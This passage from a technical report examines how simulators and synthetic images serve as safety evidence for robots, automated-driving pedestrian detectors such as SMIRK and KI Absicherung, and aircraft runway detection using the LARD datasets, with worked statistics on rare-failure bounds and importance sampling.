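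The method gave almost no benefit on a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues measured how closely the robot followed speed commands in 200 real runs, each paired with a simulated run, and added 400 simulated runs. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.07, and the variance of the estimate hardly changed. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a small model that predicts the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but cut the variance by only about 6 per cent.

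The team estimates that this gain is equivalent to running 38 per cent more real tests. That figure leaves out the pairs used to train the model. By the team's formula, 145 pairs would give the precision of 200 real tests, but the 50 used for training bring the total to 195. The model would save more real tests if engineers could train it on data from elsewhere. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues used open-loop tests, which are easier to run, to predict closed-loop results. A model trained only on other types of scenario improved the correlation between the two.

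Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a robot arm that picks up and places objects. They collected about 120 items, mostly toy kitchen goods, made a three-dimensional model of each from a single photograph, and repeated the real trials in a physics simulator. Each trial was scored from 0 to 1, with partial credit for grasping the object but failing to place it. Each estimate used 60 real trials paired with their simulated versions, plus several hundred or more simulated trials with other objects.

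| Controller | Starting positions | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to pick up a tomato | Five | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose, adapted to seven objects | Four | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General-purpose, adapted to seven objects | Three of the same four | −0.05 | None |

The last two rows differ only in whether the researchers included the most difficult starting position. Without it, the simulator gave no useful information about which trials would go worse. Much of the correlation of 0.59 therefore came from that one position being hard in both simulation and reality, and the engineers could have learned that it was hard from a few real trials.

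The rule of thumb predicts larger savings, of about 52 per cent for a correlation of 0.72. One reason is that Badithela and colleagues fixed the weight at 1. Another is that their confidence intervals are guaranteed to be valid for any number of trials, which makes them wider than approximate ones. Luo and colleagues estimate the variance from the pairs, so their interval can be too narrow if the pairs happen to vary little. When Badithela and colleagues compared the methods using one simulator setting as a stand-in for reality, the Sim2Val intervals contained the true value less often as the number of simulated runs grew. An authority should prefer the wider intervals, because an overly narrow interval makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

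More recent work on robots, such as *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), uses the same paired correction and guaranteed intervals. It builds its simulated scenes with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs.

### The limit for rare failures

Every real failure either also happens in simulation or is a false pass. If each rate is a share of all scenarios, then

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + false-pass rate.

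Suppose a developer runs a million simulated scenarios without a failure and 1,000 paired tests without a false pass. By the 3/n rule, the simulated failure rate is below 0.0003 per cent and the false-pass rate is below 0.3 per cent.

The developer can therefore claim a real failure rate of at most about 0.3 per cent, and a billion more simulated runs would barely change that. If the car passed all 1,000 paired tests on the track, those tests alone support the 0.3 per cent figure, and the million simulated runs have added nothing. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 scenarios this way would take 300,000 paired tests.

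The combined estimator has the same limit. If none of the pairs contains a real failure, the real results do not vary, so engineers cannot calculate the correlation between real and simulated results. The true correlation would usually be low anyway. Chen and colleagues show how to calculate it from the real failure rate and the shares of real failures and real passes that the simulator reproduces. The table applies their formula to a simulator that reproduces 90 per cent of real failures and raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 scenarios that the real car would pass.

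| Real failure rate | Correlation | Real tests saved, with plenty of simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.94 | 88% |
| 1% | 0.90 | 81% |
| 0.1% | 0.65 | 43% |
| 0.01% | 0.27 | 7% |

The simulator is equally good in every row. But at a failure rate of 0.01 per cent, a million scenarios contain only 100 real failures. It reproduces 90 of them and adds about 1,000 false alarms, so most of the failures it reports are not real.

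*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference between a simulated and a real failure estimate to chance in the simulated sample, chance in the real sample, and the simulator's bias. More simulated runs reduce only the first. In the paper's invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 per cent). The developer wants 95 per cent confidence that the two estimates are within 2 percentage points of each other, but reaches only 83 per cent. After improving the simulator, the developer meets the target and runs another 50,000 simulated scenarios, which give a rate between 2.69 and 2.98 per cent.

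That narrow interval describes only the simulator. Allowing for the 2-point tolerance, the interval for the road is roughly 0.7 to 5.0 per cent, while the 500 road scenarios alone give about 1.8 to 5.0 per cent. The 50,000 runs have therefore added no precision. Zhao and colleagues also warn that when failures are very rare, a small road sample will usually contain none. A simulator that is wrong in the same way can then pass the check.

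### Assumptions that would support a lower rate

To claim less than 0.3 per cent from 1,000 pairs, a developer has to assume something about the failures it has not seen. One option is to assume that the simulator reproduces at least a certain share s of real failures. The simulated failure rate is then at least s times the real one, so

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate / s.

If s is 0.9, a million clean simulated runs support a real failure rate below about 0.0003 per cent, roughly 900 times lower than before. Engineers can test this assumption by collecting real failures and repeating them in simulation. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, reports that 29 clean trials are enough to bound a rate below 10 per cent, so a simulator that reproduces 29 out of 29 real failures probably misses fewer than one in ten.

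This works only if those 29 failures are typical of the ones still to come. Developers fix the failures they know about, and the remaining ones may involve effects nobody thought to simulate. A stricter test is to stop changing the simulator and use only failures discovered afterwards. The assumption can be badly wrong. In the model-car experiment described earlier, the real car failed seven runs on two courses where the purely simulated car never failed.

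Another assumption is that the simulator's errors are small and vary smoothly. Suppose real and simulated stopping distances differ by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. A car that stops in simulation with 1.2 metres to spare would then hit the pedestrian in reality about once in a billion such stops. Engineers can use their 1,000 pairs to check the distribution only for errors up to about 0.6 metres, because a sample of that size should contain hardly any larger ones, so the one-in-a-billion figure relies on extrapolation. The assumption is reasonable for brakes but much less so for a learned detector, which can miss a pedestrian altogether and make the stopping point wrong by many metres.

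A developer could also assume that false passes happen only in certain conditions, such as low sun. If 1,000 paired tests in low sun produce no false pass, the false-pass rate there is at most 3/1,000, or 0.3 per cent. If low sun accounts for 2 per cent of driving, false passes in low sun add at most 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 per cent to the real failure rate. The other 98 per cent of driving also needs paired tests, chosen at random. A single false pass there refutes the assumption. If n tests there produce none, those tests alone show only that the false-pass rate in the other 98 per cent is at most 3/n.

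Zhao and colleagues would use Bayesian statistics to combine other evidence, expressed as a prior belief, with test results. The prior could be based on how good the simulator's physical models are and how well the simulator was developed. To avoid an overconfident prior, statisticians can specify only the part they can justify and use the most pessimistic prior consistent with it. But choosing suitable priors for automated vehicles remains an open problem. An assessor can ask what evidence supports the prior and how much the claimed failure rate would rise under a more sceptical one.

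### Finding failures faster

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles*, attribute the difficulty of making automated cars safe to the rarity of dangerous events and the number of factors that vary in traffic. Almost every mile of ordinary simulated traffic is uneventful. Importance sampling wastes fewer miles by making dangerous events more common in the test and then correcting the results for the change.

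Suppose a pedestrian steps out suddenly in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the car hits 5 per cent of those who do. The collision rate is 0.0001 × 0.05, or five in a million encounters. Engineers who sampled encounters as they naturally occur would need five million runs to see about 25 collisions. Instead, they make the pedestrian step out in half the runs. Each of those runs gets the weight

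w = natural probability / test probability = 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002.

In 1,000 runs, about 500 pedestrians step out and the car hits 25 of them. The estimated collision rate is 25 × 0.0002 / 1,000, which is again five in a million, but it took 5,000 times fewer runs.

The result is only as accurate as the natural probability used to calculate it. If pedestrians actually step out once in 2,000 encounters, the true collision rate is five times the estimate, and the simulated runs cannot reveal the error. The test must also include every kind of situation in which the car might fail. If the engineers never simulate a pedestrian walking out from behind a bus, weighting the other runs cannot account for the collisions this would cause.

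*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) framed safety as the probability that the shortest time to collision falls below a threshold in a simulated drive through standard traffic. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, trained the surrounding vehicles to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre and which one to make. These vehicles otherwise drove normally. The importance weight for a drive is a product with one factor for every altered decision, so altering only a few decisions keeps the weight from varying too much over a long drive. The method reduced the test miles required without biasing the estimate. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) combined importance sampling with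 control variates and used several stand-in models of the car, so the result did not depend on any one model being accurate.

Feng and colleagues went further in 2023 by training the adversaries only on the safety-critical moments of driving. They tested a real car among virtual vehicles on an urban test track in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and a highway track in nearby Ypsilanti. University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) gives a 99.99 per cent reduction in test miles, a factor of 10,000, although its headline gives a factor of 1,000 for time and cost. At a factor of 10,000, the failure-free miles needed to show that a car matches the American death rate would fall from 275 million to 27,500.

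Those 27,500 miles would support the claim only if the virtual drivers behave dangerously as often, and in the same ways, as real ones. The vehicles around the car were also virtual, so the experiment could not test whether the car's sensors would detect real ones. When failures are rare, importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed to show that the simulated failure rate is low, but it does not reduce the false-pass rate. A developer with a perfect record in accelerated simulation and 1,000 clean pairs is still left with an upper limit of about 0.3 per cent.

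Finding failures quickly is also different from making the car safer. Zhao and colleagues compare spreading tests evenly over types of scenario with sampling scenarios at random, as often as they occur on the road. Suppose a developer has 1,000 tests and ten types of scenario, and a defect affects only one type. Even spreading gives that type 100 tests. If the type makes up 1 per cent of driving, random sampling gives it only about 10. If it makes up half of driving, random sampling gives it about 500 and is more likely to expose the defect.

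Similar techniques can help choose the scenarios that engineers repeat on a track. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) selects cases from recorded everyday driving that both represent it and cover its high-risk extremes. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives a general method for deciding what to measure next. A model predicts every outcome, and researchers measure mostly the cases where it is least certain and update the model after each result. They divide each prediction error by the probability of choosing that case, which keeps the estimate right on average.

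A developer with 20,000 simulated scenarios and 200 track tests would spend most of the track time on scenarios where the simulated car only just passes or fails. Every scenario still needs some chance of being selected, including those the simulated car passes easily, because an effect missing from the simulation, such as glare, can cause a false pass in any of them.

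## Pedestrian detection: two safety arguments built on synthetic images

Two research projects based safety arguments for pedestrian detectors largely on synthetic images. SMIRK, from Sweden, is a small emergency-braking system with a complete published safety case. KI Absicherung, German for "safeguarding AI", was an industry project that generated street scenes to find out when detectors fail. Both date from around 2022, and detectors have improved since, so the exact scores matter less than how each project used them as evidence.

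### From hazard to requirement in SMIRK

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe SMIRK, a system that brakes when a car is about to hit a pedestrian. They built it to run in the simulator Pro-SiVIC and warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. A radar tracks objects ahead. When the time to collision falls below 4 seconds, the detector, a YOLOv5 neural network, looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A separate network, the monitor, checks whether the object resembles the training images. SMIRK brakes only if the detector finds a pedestrian and the monitor accepts the image.

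The team chose a very small operational design domain so that it could finish the whole argument. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a country road in clear daylight. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line at constant speed.

The team built SMIRK's safety argument using AMLAS, a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a process for producing safety evidence and patterns for arranging it into a safety case. Developers define what the learned component has to do for the safety of the system, write requirements for it, collect data, train the model, verify it on unseen data, and test it inside the complete system. Each of the six stages ends with its own argument. SMIRK's safety case contains 34 items, including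 documents, data sets and the trained model.

The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. Missing a pedestrian is the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake, whereas a driver can do almost nothing about sudden ghost braking. The requirements therefore allow the detector to miss pedestrians within 50 metres in up to 7 per cent of images, but to produce no more than one false detection per 1,000 images. This trade-off depends on an attentive driver, so the developer of a driverless shuttle could not copy it.

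The numerical limits have a weaker basis. The team adapted them from earlier research on pedestrian crossings, and took the required accuracy of 93 per cent from an example in the AMLAS guidance. It then checked in trials that this figure suited SMIRK. It did not calculate how many injuries a detector with 93 per cent accuracy would allow, so the tests can show that the detector meets the limits but not that the limits are strict enough.

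### Eight simulated people

AMLAS also requires developers to specify the data. SMIRK's data requirements cover relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. For example, the images must include pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, and the box around each pedestrian may be at most 10 per cent larger than necessary.

The simulator, Pro-SiVIC, had eight suitable human figures. The team ran each one through 616 scenarios, in which it crossed the road from either side or walked along it at 1 to 4 metres per second. The simulator labelled the pedestrian pixel by pixel in the images from these 4,928 scenarios. The team added 100 scenarios with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders as examples of objects that are not pedestrians.

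Training, internal testing and final verification each used different human figures. The training images showed two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. For verification, engineers from a company that had not developed the model used a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. This was good practice because the detector could not pass by memorising the figures it was trained on. But the 208,884 verification images show only three people in one kind of landscape, and consecutive images are a tenth of a second apart, so they are weak evidence of how well the detector would detect other people.

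The team also compared its data with Swedish accident statistics. One of the eight SMIRK pedestrian figures is a child (12.5 per cent), and children make up 12 per cent of pedestrians killed in Sweden. However, the child appeared only in the verification set, so the detector learned only from adults.

### Limits met and missed

The table gives the verification results for the four requirements that count detection errors, with and without the monitor.

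| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with the pedestrian found, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with the pedestrian missed, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

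The detector alone produces too many false detections. Adding the monitor fixes this but produces too many sequences with repeated misses, so neither version meets all four limits. Borg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement. Their written requirement allows 1 per cent of sequences to contain more than one miss, but their test table allows 3 per cent.

SMIRK met the two remaining performance requirements. The largest error in a pedestrian's position was 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds to process, against a limit of 100.

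False detections are harder to interpret than they appear in the table. About half of the detector's 330 false detections were pyramids. Most of the rest were children the detector had found but outlined badly, and braking for them would have been correct. But only 3 per cent of the verification images contain no pedestrian. The rate of false detections per image would be much higher on a road where the car often met objects that resemble people.

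The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar images well, so a large error suggests that the object is unlike the training data. It rejected every cube and pyramid in the verification set. It also rejected many people:

| Figure | Images | Missed by the detector | Missed with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 69,291 | 74 | 87 |
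| Child | 69,301 | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 69,292 | 54 | 2,600 |

Nearly all of the child's misses occurred beyond 80 metres, where the requirements do not apply. The problem is the construction worker, who accounts for 2,546 of the monitor's 2,762 additional misses, all of which occurred within 50 metres. The three pedestrians went through the same scenarios, so each appears in about 30,700 images at that range. The additional misses alone are therefore about 8.3 per cent of the worker's images, above the limit of 7 per cent. The team checked the limits separately for the child but not for the worker, and the failure does not show in the overall rate of 3.2 per cent.

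The monitor may have scored the worker badly because it was trained only on people in casual and business dress. It measures how much an image differs from its training data, so an unfamiliar person can score as badly as a pyramid. SMIRK therefore only partly met its requirement to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. The worker was the only man in the verification set, so the team reported these results under "male pedestrians", and the effects of clothing and sex cannot be separated.

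Another subgroup contains "occluded" pedestrians, which the team defined as those partly cut off by the edge of the image. The detector alone missed 16 per cent of them, and the detector with the monitor missed 22 per cent. These misses matter because a pedestrian close to the car and entering the camera's view may be about to step in front of the car. Despite the subgroup's name, the results do not cover pedestrians behind parked cars, because the simulated road contained no objects that could block the camera's view of them.

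### Braking in the simulator

The team then checked the complete system in closed-loop tests. It listed possible values for the pedestrian's appearance, position, distance, speed and direction, and for the car's speed, and selected 25 of the 2,430 combinations. Contrary to the team's description, these 25 cannot cover every pair of values, because six appearances and five directions alone make 30 pairs. Only one of the 25 has a pedestrian coming straight towards the car.

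SMIRK started to brake in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. One collision occurred in the scenario where the pedestrian ran straight towards the car from 20 metres away. The car was travelling at 16 metres per second (58 km/h) and hit her at 15.99 metres per second. Immediate full braking on dry asphalt would have more than halved its speed before the impact, so something must have delayed the brakes. The team measured no delay between the radar's warning and the decision to brake, but that measurement would not show whether the warning came late or the brakes responded slowly. In the other collision, braking reduced the speed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second.

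Both collisions counted as passes because the test required SMIRK only to start braking. With a limit on impact speed, the first would have failed. According to its requirements, SMIRK is also meant to reduce speed when a collision is unavoidable.

The team also ran 13 scenarios with simple shapes, in which SMIRK never braked, and repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10 per cent. The construction worker appeared in four scenarios and their four repeats, and SMIRK braked every time. These eight runs give little reassurance, because even if the monitor rejected him in 8 per cent of encounters, SMIRK would still brake in all eight about half the time.

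### Where the claim stays inside the simulator

An AMLAS safety case includes the claim that the test platform represents the platform on which the system will operate. For SMIRK, both are the Pro-SiVIC simulator, so the claim is true by definition. The safety case therefore supports no claim about a real car, even if every earlier step in the argument is correct.

Borg and colleagues expect the requirements to carry over to a real vehicle, but say that the work on data and deployment would change the most. The developer would need images from the actual camera, showing many different people on real country roads, and realistic examples of things the detector must ignore, such as road signs, bins and animals. In the simulator, nothing appears beside the road unless an engineer puts it there, and the team names this lack of variety as a main lesson of the project. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 independent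 real images without a false detection would support the limit of one per 1,000. The images would have to come from different places, because consecutive video frames are not independent.

The radar needs its own evidence. The team used one radar signature for all pedestrians and a simpler one for all shapes, and acknowledges that more elaborate signatures might have changed the results. Finally, paired track tests with a dummy pedestrian would show whether the real car brakes when the simulated one does, including in the scenario that ended at almost full speed.

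The team suggested moving SMIRK to other simulators and comparing it with real tests. No work since 2025 appears to have extended its safety case to a real vehicle. The published code and data are still useful as a complete example whose arithmetic anyone can check, as with the construction worker.

### Why KI Absicherung made its own pedestrians

KI Absicherung addressed pedestrian detection in busy city streets, a larger problem than SMIRK's. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* (2022), 24 partners worked on the project from July 2019 to June 2022 with a budget of €41 million. Volkswagen led it, and the other partners included BMW, Bosch, Continental and Intel. fortiss' *KI Absicherung* describes the aim as producing an example of a complete safety argument for an AI function, with pedestrian detection as the test case.

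The partners wanted to know under which conditions a detector fails. Real recordings are poorly suited to this because many conditions change at once and people have to label the images by hand. A renderer can change conditions deliberately and label the images exactly. *VALERIE22* (Grau and Hagn, 2023) describes how Intel's software, developed within the project, builds a street, fills it with cars, trees and people, and then varies details such as the street's width or the time of day.

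The software also records how much of each pedestrian is visible. In one published example, a person about 70 metres away would cover 315 pixels, but another object hides 309 of them, so the person is 98 per cent occluded. The file identifies the object hiding the person and gives several measures of contrast. Nobody could label a photograph this precisely, because a photograph does not contain the hidden pixels.

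With such software, engineers can render the same woman at the same spot many times and move a parked car so that it covers 10 per cent of her, then 20, and so on. If the detector stops detecting her at 60 per cent, the cause must be the occlusion. They can vary her pose or the brightness of the wall behind her in the same way, and create situations that are dangerous to stage or rare in recordings. *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (2023) applies this reasoning to object detectors in general. It uses synthetic images to search for groups of objects that detectors get wrong, because real data are unlikely to cover all the rare groups.

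*SynPeDS* (Stauner, Blank and colleagues, 2022) presents the project's main data set, which includes scenarios designed to cover conditions that are relevant to safety or likely to reduce performance. Parts of it also record the pedestrians' poses and label their body parts. Stauner and colleagues do not claim that the data set is complete or free of bias.

### The conditions that make detectors fail

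In *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022) used the project's data to compare 21 possible causes of failure. They trained six detectors on more than 200,000 synthetic samples and examined how the share of pedestrians detected varied with each factor. They counted a factor as limiting only if it made detection worse regardless of how often it occurred in the training data. This excludes factors that make detection worse only because they were rare in training, as fog might be.

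Nine factors qualified, and occlusion had the strongest effect. The others were distance, the pedestrian's height in the image, crowding, fog, wet surfaces and three measures of how sharp the edges in the image are. One of these covers only a thin band around the pedestrian's outline and is low for someone in a black jacket in front of a dark building.

Contrast, which the researchers defined as the variation in brightness within the box around the pedestrian, did not qualify. The two results are compatible because a pedestrian in a black jacket and white trousers has high contrast inside the box, but the jacket can still blend into a dark wall. An engineer who varied only the contrast inside the box could therefore wrongly conclude that the detector was insensitive to lighting and clothing. Bayzidi and colleagues advise against dismissing the factors that did not qualify before testing them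 with more balanced data.

This study found correlations across a whole data set, but correlations cannot fully separate factors that often occur together. For example, pedestrians in crowds are often occluded, and distant pedestrians appear small. With synthetic images, the study could have separated such factors by rendering the same scene again with one change.

Another method can reveal weaknesses that nobody has listed in advance. *Validation of Pedestrian Detectors by Classification of Visual Detection Impairing Factors* describes a classifier that predicts whether a detector should find a pedestrian, using only measurements such as the pedestrian's occlusion and contrast. If the detector misses someone who is close, well lit and fully visible, poor visibility cannot be the reason, but the training data may lack people of that age or in that pose. SMIRK's construction worker is a case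 of this kind, because the detector found him almost every time and only the monitor, trained on three other figures, rejected him.

### How the weaknesses entered the argument

Fraunhofer IAIS says the project's method is to find weaknesses systematically, measure them and reduce them. For example, if tests show that a detector misses half of the pedestrians whose legs are hidden, the developer retrains it with more such examples, repeats the test and puts both results into the safety case, with a reason why the remaining misses are tolerable. Grau and Hagn report that retraining a detector with more emphasis on pedestrians who are hard to see improved its overall performance.

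An argument of this form is more informative than a single score because an assessor can see which conditions the developer considered and which errors remain in each. Its weakness is that the list of conditions may be incomplete. A detector can do well on all 21 factors and fail on a 22nd, such as people carrying umbrellas, and the classifier helps only if the synthetic images include such people.

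Fraunhofer IAIS calls the result an industry consensus on method. Agreement on how to build a safety argument does not show that any particular detector is safe. The partners planned to pass the result to the committees working on ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles that ISO published in December 2024.

### What transferred to real images

The strongest evidence that the synthetic pedestrians resemble real ones comes from a training experiment. Grau and Hagn trained a network on synthetic images to mark which pixels belong to people, and tested it on real German street scenes. It scored less than 1 per cent below a network trained on real images from the same collection. Adding different human figures improved the results, but adding more images of the same figures was not useful.

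One batch of SynPeDS images even made the results worse. The cause was probably a bias in where the pedestrians stood, which the researchers discovered from the positions recorded in the exact labels. The problem appeared because the final test used real photographs. A developer who had tested only on synthetic images with the same bias might have missed it.

There is less evidence that weaknesses transfer to real images. Bayzidi and colleagues repeated their analysis with detectors trained on CityPersons, a collection of real street images. Occlusion had a similar effect in both cases, but the effects of edge strength, pedestrian brightness and the difference in contrast between pedestrian and background differed more. Edge strength was one of the nine limiting factors, so even a factor that passed their test could behave differently on real images. They could not measure fog in the real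 images.

The agreement on occlusion is also less independent than it looks. The researchers trained the same detectors on synthetic images before training them on real ones, so the detectors may have kept some weaknesses from the synthetic training. Because each group of detectors was tested on a different kind of image, a difference between the results could come from the detectors or from the images. Running one detector on matched real and synthetic pedestrians would separate these two causes.

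*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) continues the search for weaknesses with real data, looking for groups of pedestrians that networks trained on real driving scenes handle badly. It concentrates on larger pedestrians, who are usually closer to the car, because the many errors on small, distant ones would otherwise dominate the search. The method needs labels describing every pedestrian. Some real data sets include labels for occlusion, but someone has to add those for other characteristics, which a renderer would supply automatically.

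*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examined how pose and occlusion affect detectors trained on CityPersons. Hiding joints of the lower body raised the miss rate by 21.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. Detectors also found people more reliably from behind than from the front. A single occlusion percentage, like the one in the synthetic labels, doesn't show which part of the body is hidden. At the same percentage, a detector is more likely to miss a pedestrian whose legs are behind a parked car than one whose upper body is behind a low branch.

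Engineers can combine the strengths of both kinds of data by testing the detector on synthetic pedestrians in each condition and checking the results on a smaller number of real ones. Suppose a detector finds 98 per cent of fully visible synthetic pedestrians, 90 per cent of partly hidden ones and 60 per cent of those whose legs are covered. If real recordings show that these groups make up 70, 20 and 10 per cent of pedestrians, the predicted overall rate is

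0.70 × 98 + 0.20 × 90 + 0.10 × 60 = 92.6 per cent.

The prediction is valid only if, within each group, the detector performs as well on real pedestrians as on synthetic ones. Checking the 60 per cent figure to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 real pedestrians with covered legs, which means recording about 3,700 pedestrians in all. If the real rate turns out to be 40 per cent, the engineers know which part of the simulation is wrong, and they can use the real figure for that group until they correct it.

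## Runway detection for aircraft landing

A runway is easier for a camera to detect than a pedestrian because it stays still, carries standard markings and comes into view along a narrow approach path. But the evidence is harder to collect because hardly anyone publishes images taken from the nose of an airliner, so researchers train and test runway detectors mostly on synthetic images.

Airliners can already land themselves at suitably equipped airports. According to *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025), this equipment is expensive to install and maintain, and using it reduces the number of landings per hour, so crews rely on it only in bad weather. In good visibility, a pilot has to see the runway before the last part of the landing. A camera system could help that pilot, and might do more if airlines one day fly with a single pilot.

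### From a picture to a position

Researchers usually divide the task into three stages, following a design by the Swiss company Daedalean. A neural network first draws a box around the runway in the camera image. Software crops the image to that box, and the second stage finds the runway's four corners. The third stage uses ordinary geometry to calculate the aircraft's position from the corners, whose coordinates on the ground are known.

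Small errors in the image can become large errors in the position. A camera that takes pictures 1,024 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees has a focal length of 887 pixels, so the near edge of a runway covers

width in pixels = 887 × width in metres / distance in metres.

A 45-metre-wide runway spans about 140 pixels in the camera image at 280 metres but only about 7 at 6,000 metres. At that range, a one-pixel difference in width changes the distance estimate by almost a kilometre, since 7 pixels corresponds to 5,700 metres and 6 pixels to 6,650 metres. Real systems do better by using sharper cameras and combining all four runway corners. A simulator that draws distant runway edges slightly too crisply could still make the system look more accurate than it is.

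The research below tests only the first stage, so its scores support claims about the box around the runway but not about the aircraft's position.

### The first LARD data set

To calculate an aircraft's position from a real image and check the answer, engineers need to know where the aircraft was, how it was tilted and what camera it carried. Cockpit videos on the internet lack this information, and someone has to mark the runway in each frame by hand. Companies such as Airbus and Daedalean have worked with forward-facing cameras, but Ducoffe and colleagues note that the companies' networks and training images remain private.

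In 2023 the team released LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), an open data set to fill this gap. It has 14,433 synthetic training images of 32 runways, about 2,200 synthetic test images of 79 other runways, and 103 real frames from landing videos (0.6 per cent of the total).

The synthetic images come from Google Earth Studio, which renders satellite pictures of the ground from any chosen camera position. The team enters the coordinates of a runway's corners once, and software projects them into every image of that runway. Labeling each image then takes almost no work, but a wrong coordinate puts the same error into hundreds of labels.

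The team placed the virtual camera within a "generic landing approach cone", a set of limits on the aircraft's position and tilt. This cone is the core of the system's operational design domain (ODD). *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version of the data set with different limits.

| Quantity | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.15 to 5.6 km | 0.28 to 6 km |
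| Angle of the descent path | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Sideways angle from the centreline | Up to 4° | Up to 3° |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | −8° to 0° | −15° to +5° |
| Roll (wings tilted) | Up to 10° | Up to 30° far out, 10° close in |
| Yaw (nose to one side) | Up to 10° | Up to 24° far out, 18.5° close in |

The ODD also requires clear daylight and a "piano", the row of painted stripes at the start of a runway. The clear-daylight condition was needed because Google Earth Studio, which generated the images, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team then added this limit to the ODD of the whole system. Narrowing the claim to fit the evidence is sound practice, but the aircraft then needs some way to recognise haze or dusk and stop using the detector.

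### Five image generators

Version 2 adds satellite images from ArcGIS and Bing Maps, and two flight simulators, Microsoft Flight Simulator and X-Plane. It also covers airports with several runways, which handle 80 per cent of commercial air traffic. A common file lists each camera position, so every generator can render the same view. Pagetti, Bougacha and colleagues (2025), in *LARD 2.0*, a conference presentation, give the size of each part:

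| Generator | Images | Hours to generate |
|---|---|---|
| Google Earth | 22,762 | 15 |
| Flight Simulator | 26,959 | 40 |
| X-Plane | 25,550 | 15 |
| ArcGIS | 21,863 | 15 |
| Bing Maps | 18,125 | 15 |

These add up to about 115,000 images, while the 2026 paper gives about 110,000. The team had planned roughly 30,000 per generator, with 30 views of each of about 980 runways. It discarded views from inside a hillside, runways with an implausibly bumpy surface, and images in which the markings were missing or badly degraded. It had already reduced the 300 busiest airports to 260 by dropping those with poor satellite pictures. This filtering improves the labels, but it may also remove hard cases, such as runways with worn paint, which would look degraded to a real camera too.

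Runway positions differ between the generators, often by a few metres. A 3-metre error at a corner moves the label by less than half a pixel at a distance of 6,000 metres, but by about 10 pixels at 280 metres. The team therefore remeasured every runway in each generator. It placed a virtual camera directly above the start of the runway, used a trained detector to find the piano's two lower corners in the image, and converted their pixel positions into ground coordinates.

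Pagetti and colleagues trained a second network on about 3,400 hand-labelled examples to remove unusable overhead pictures, and kept 8,000 of 12,000. Two learned components therefore help produce the labels used to evaluate a third. A developer using such labels as safety evidence would have to check a sample by hand, especially for unusual markings.

### Splitting by airport

Thirty views of one runway show the same asphalt, markings and surroundings, so a network trained on some of them and tested on others could score well by memorizing the place. Bougacha and colleagues therefore put about half the airports in the training set and the rest in the test set. This is stricter than splitting by runway, because two runways at one airport share a terminal, hills and roads.

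The test set has tens of thousands of images, but they cover only about 130 airports, which limits the independent evidence it provides. If a detector made no serious error at any of these airports, and they were a random sample of those in service, the 3/n rule would support a claim that it makes serious errors at fewer than about 2.3 per cent of airports. More images of the same airports would not lower that figure, and the claim would apply only to rendered airports.

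### Runways at the edge of the ODD

To select targets at an airport with several runways, the software labels a runway "in ODD" if the aircraft is inside that runway's approach cone, and "extended ODD" if some quantity is outside its limit but within twice that limit.

Suppose an aircraft is lined up with one runway and a parallel runway lies 400 metres to the side. From 6,000 metres away, the second runway is 3.8° to the side, so it falls in the extended band. At about 3,800 metres the angle passes 6° and the label disappears, although the runway now appears larger in the image. The detector has to learn this rule from single pictures.

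Bougacha and colleagues compared two versions of the YOLOv8 detector. One learned to find only runways inside the ODD, and the other also learned to find those in the extended band. The scores below are average precision, where 1 is perfect.

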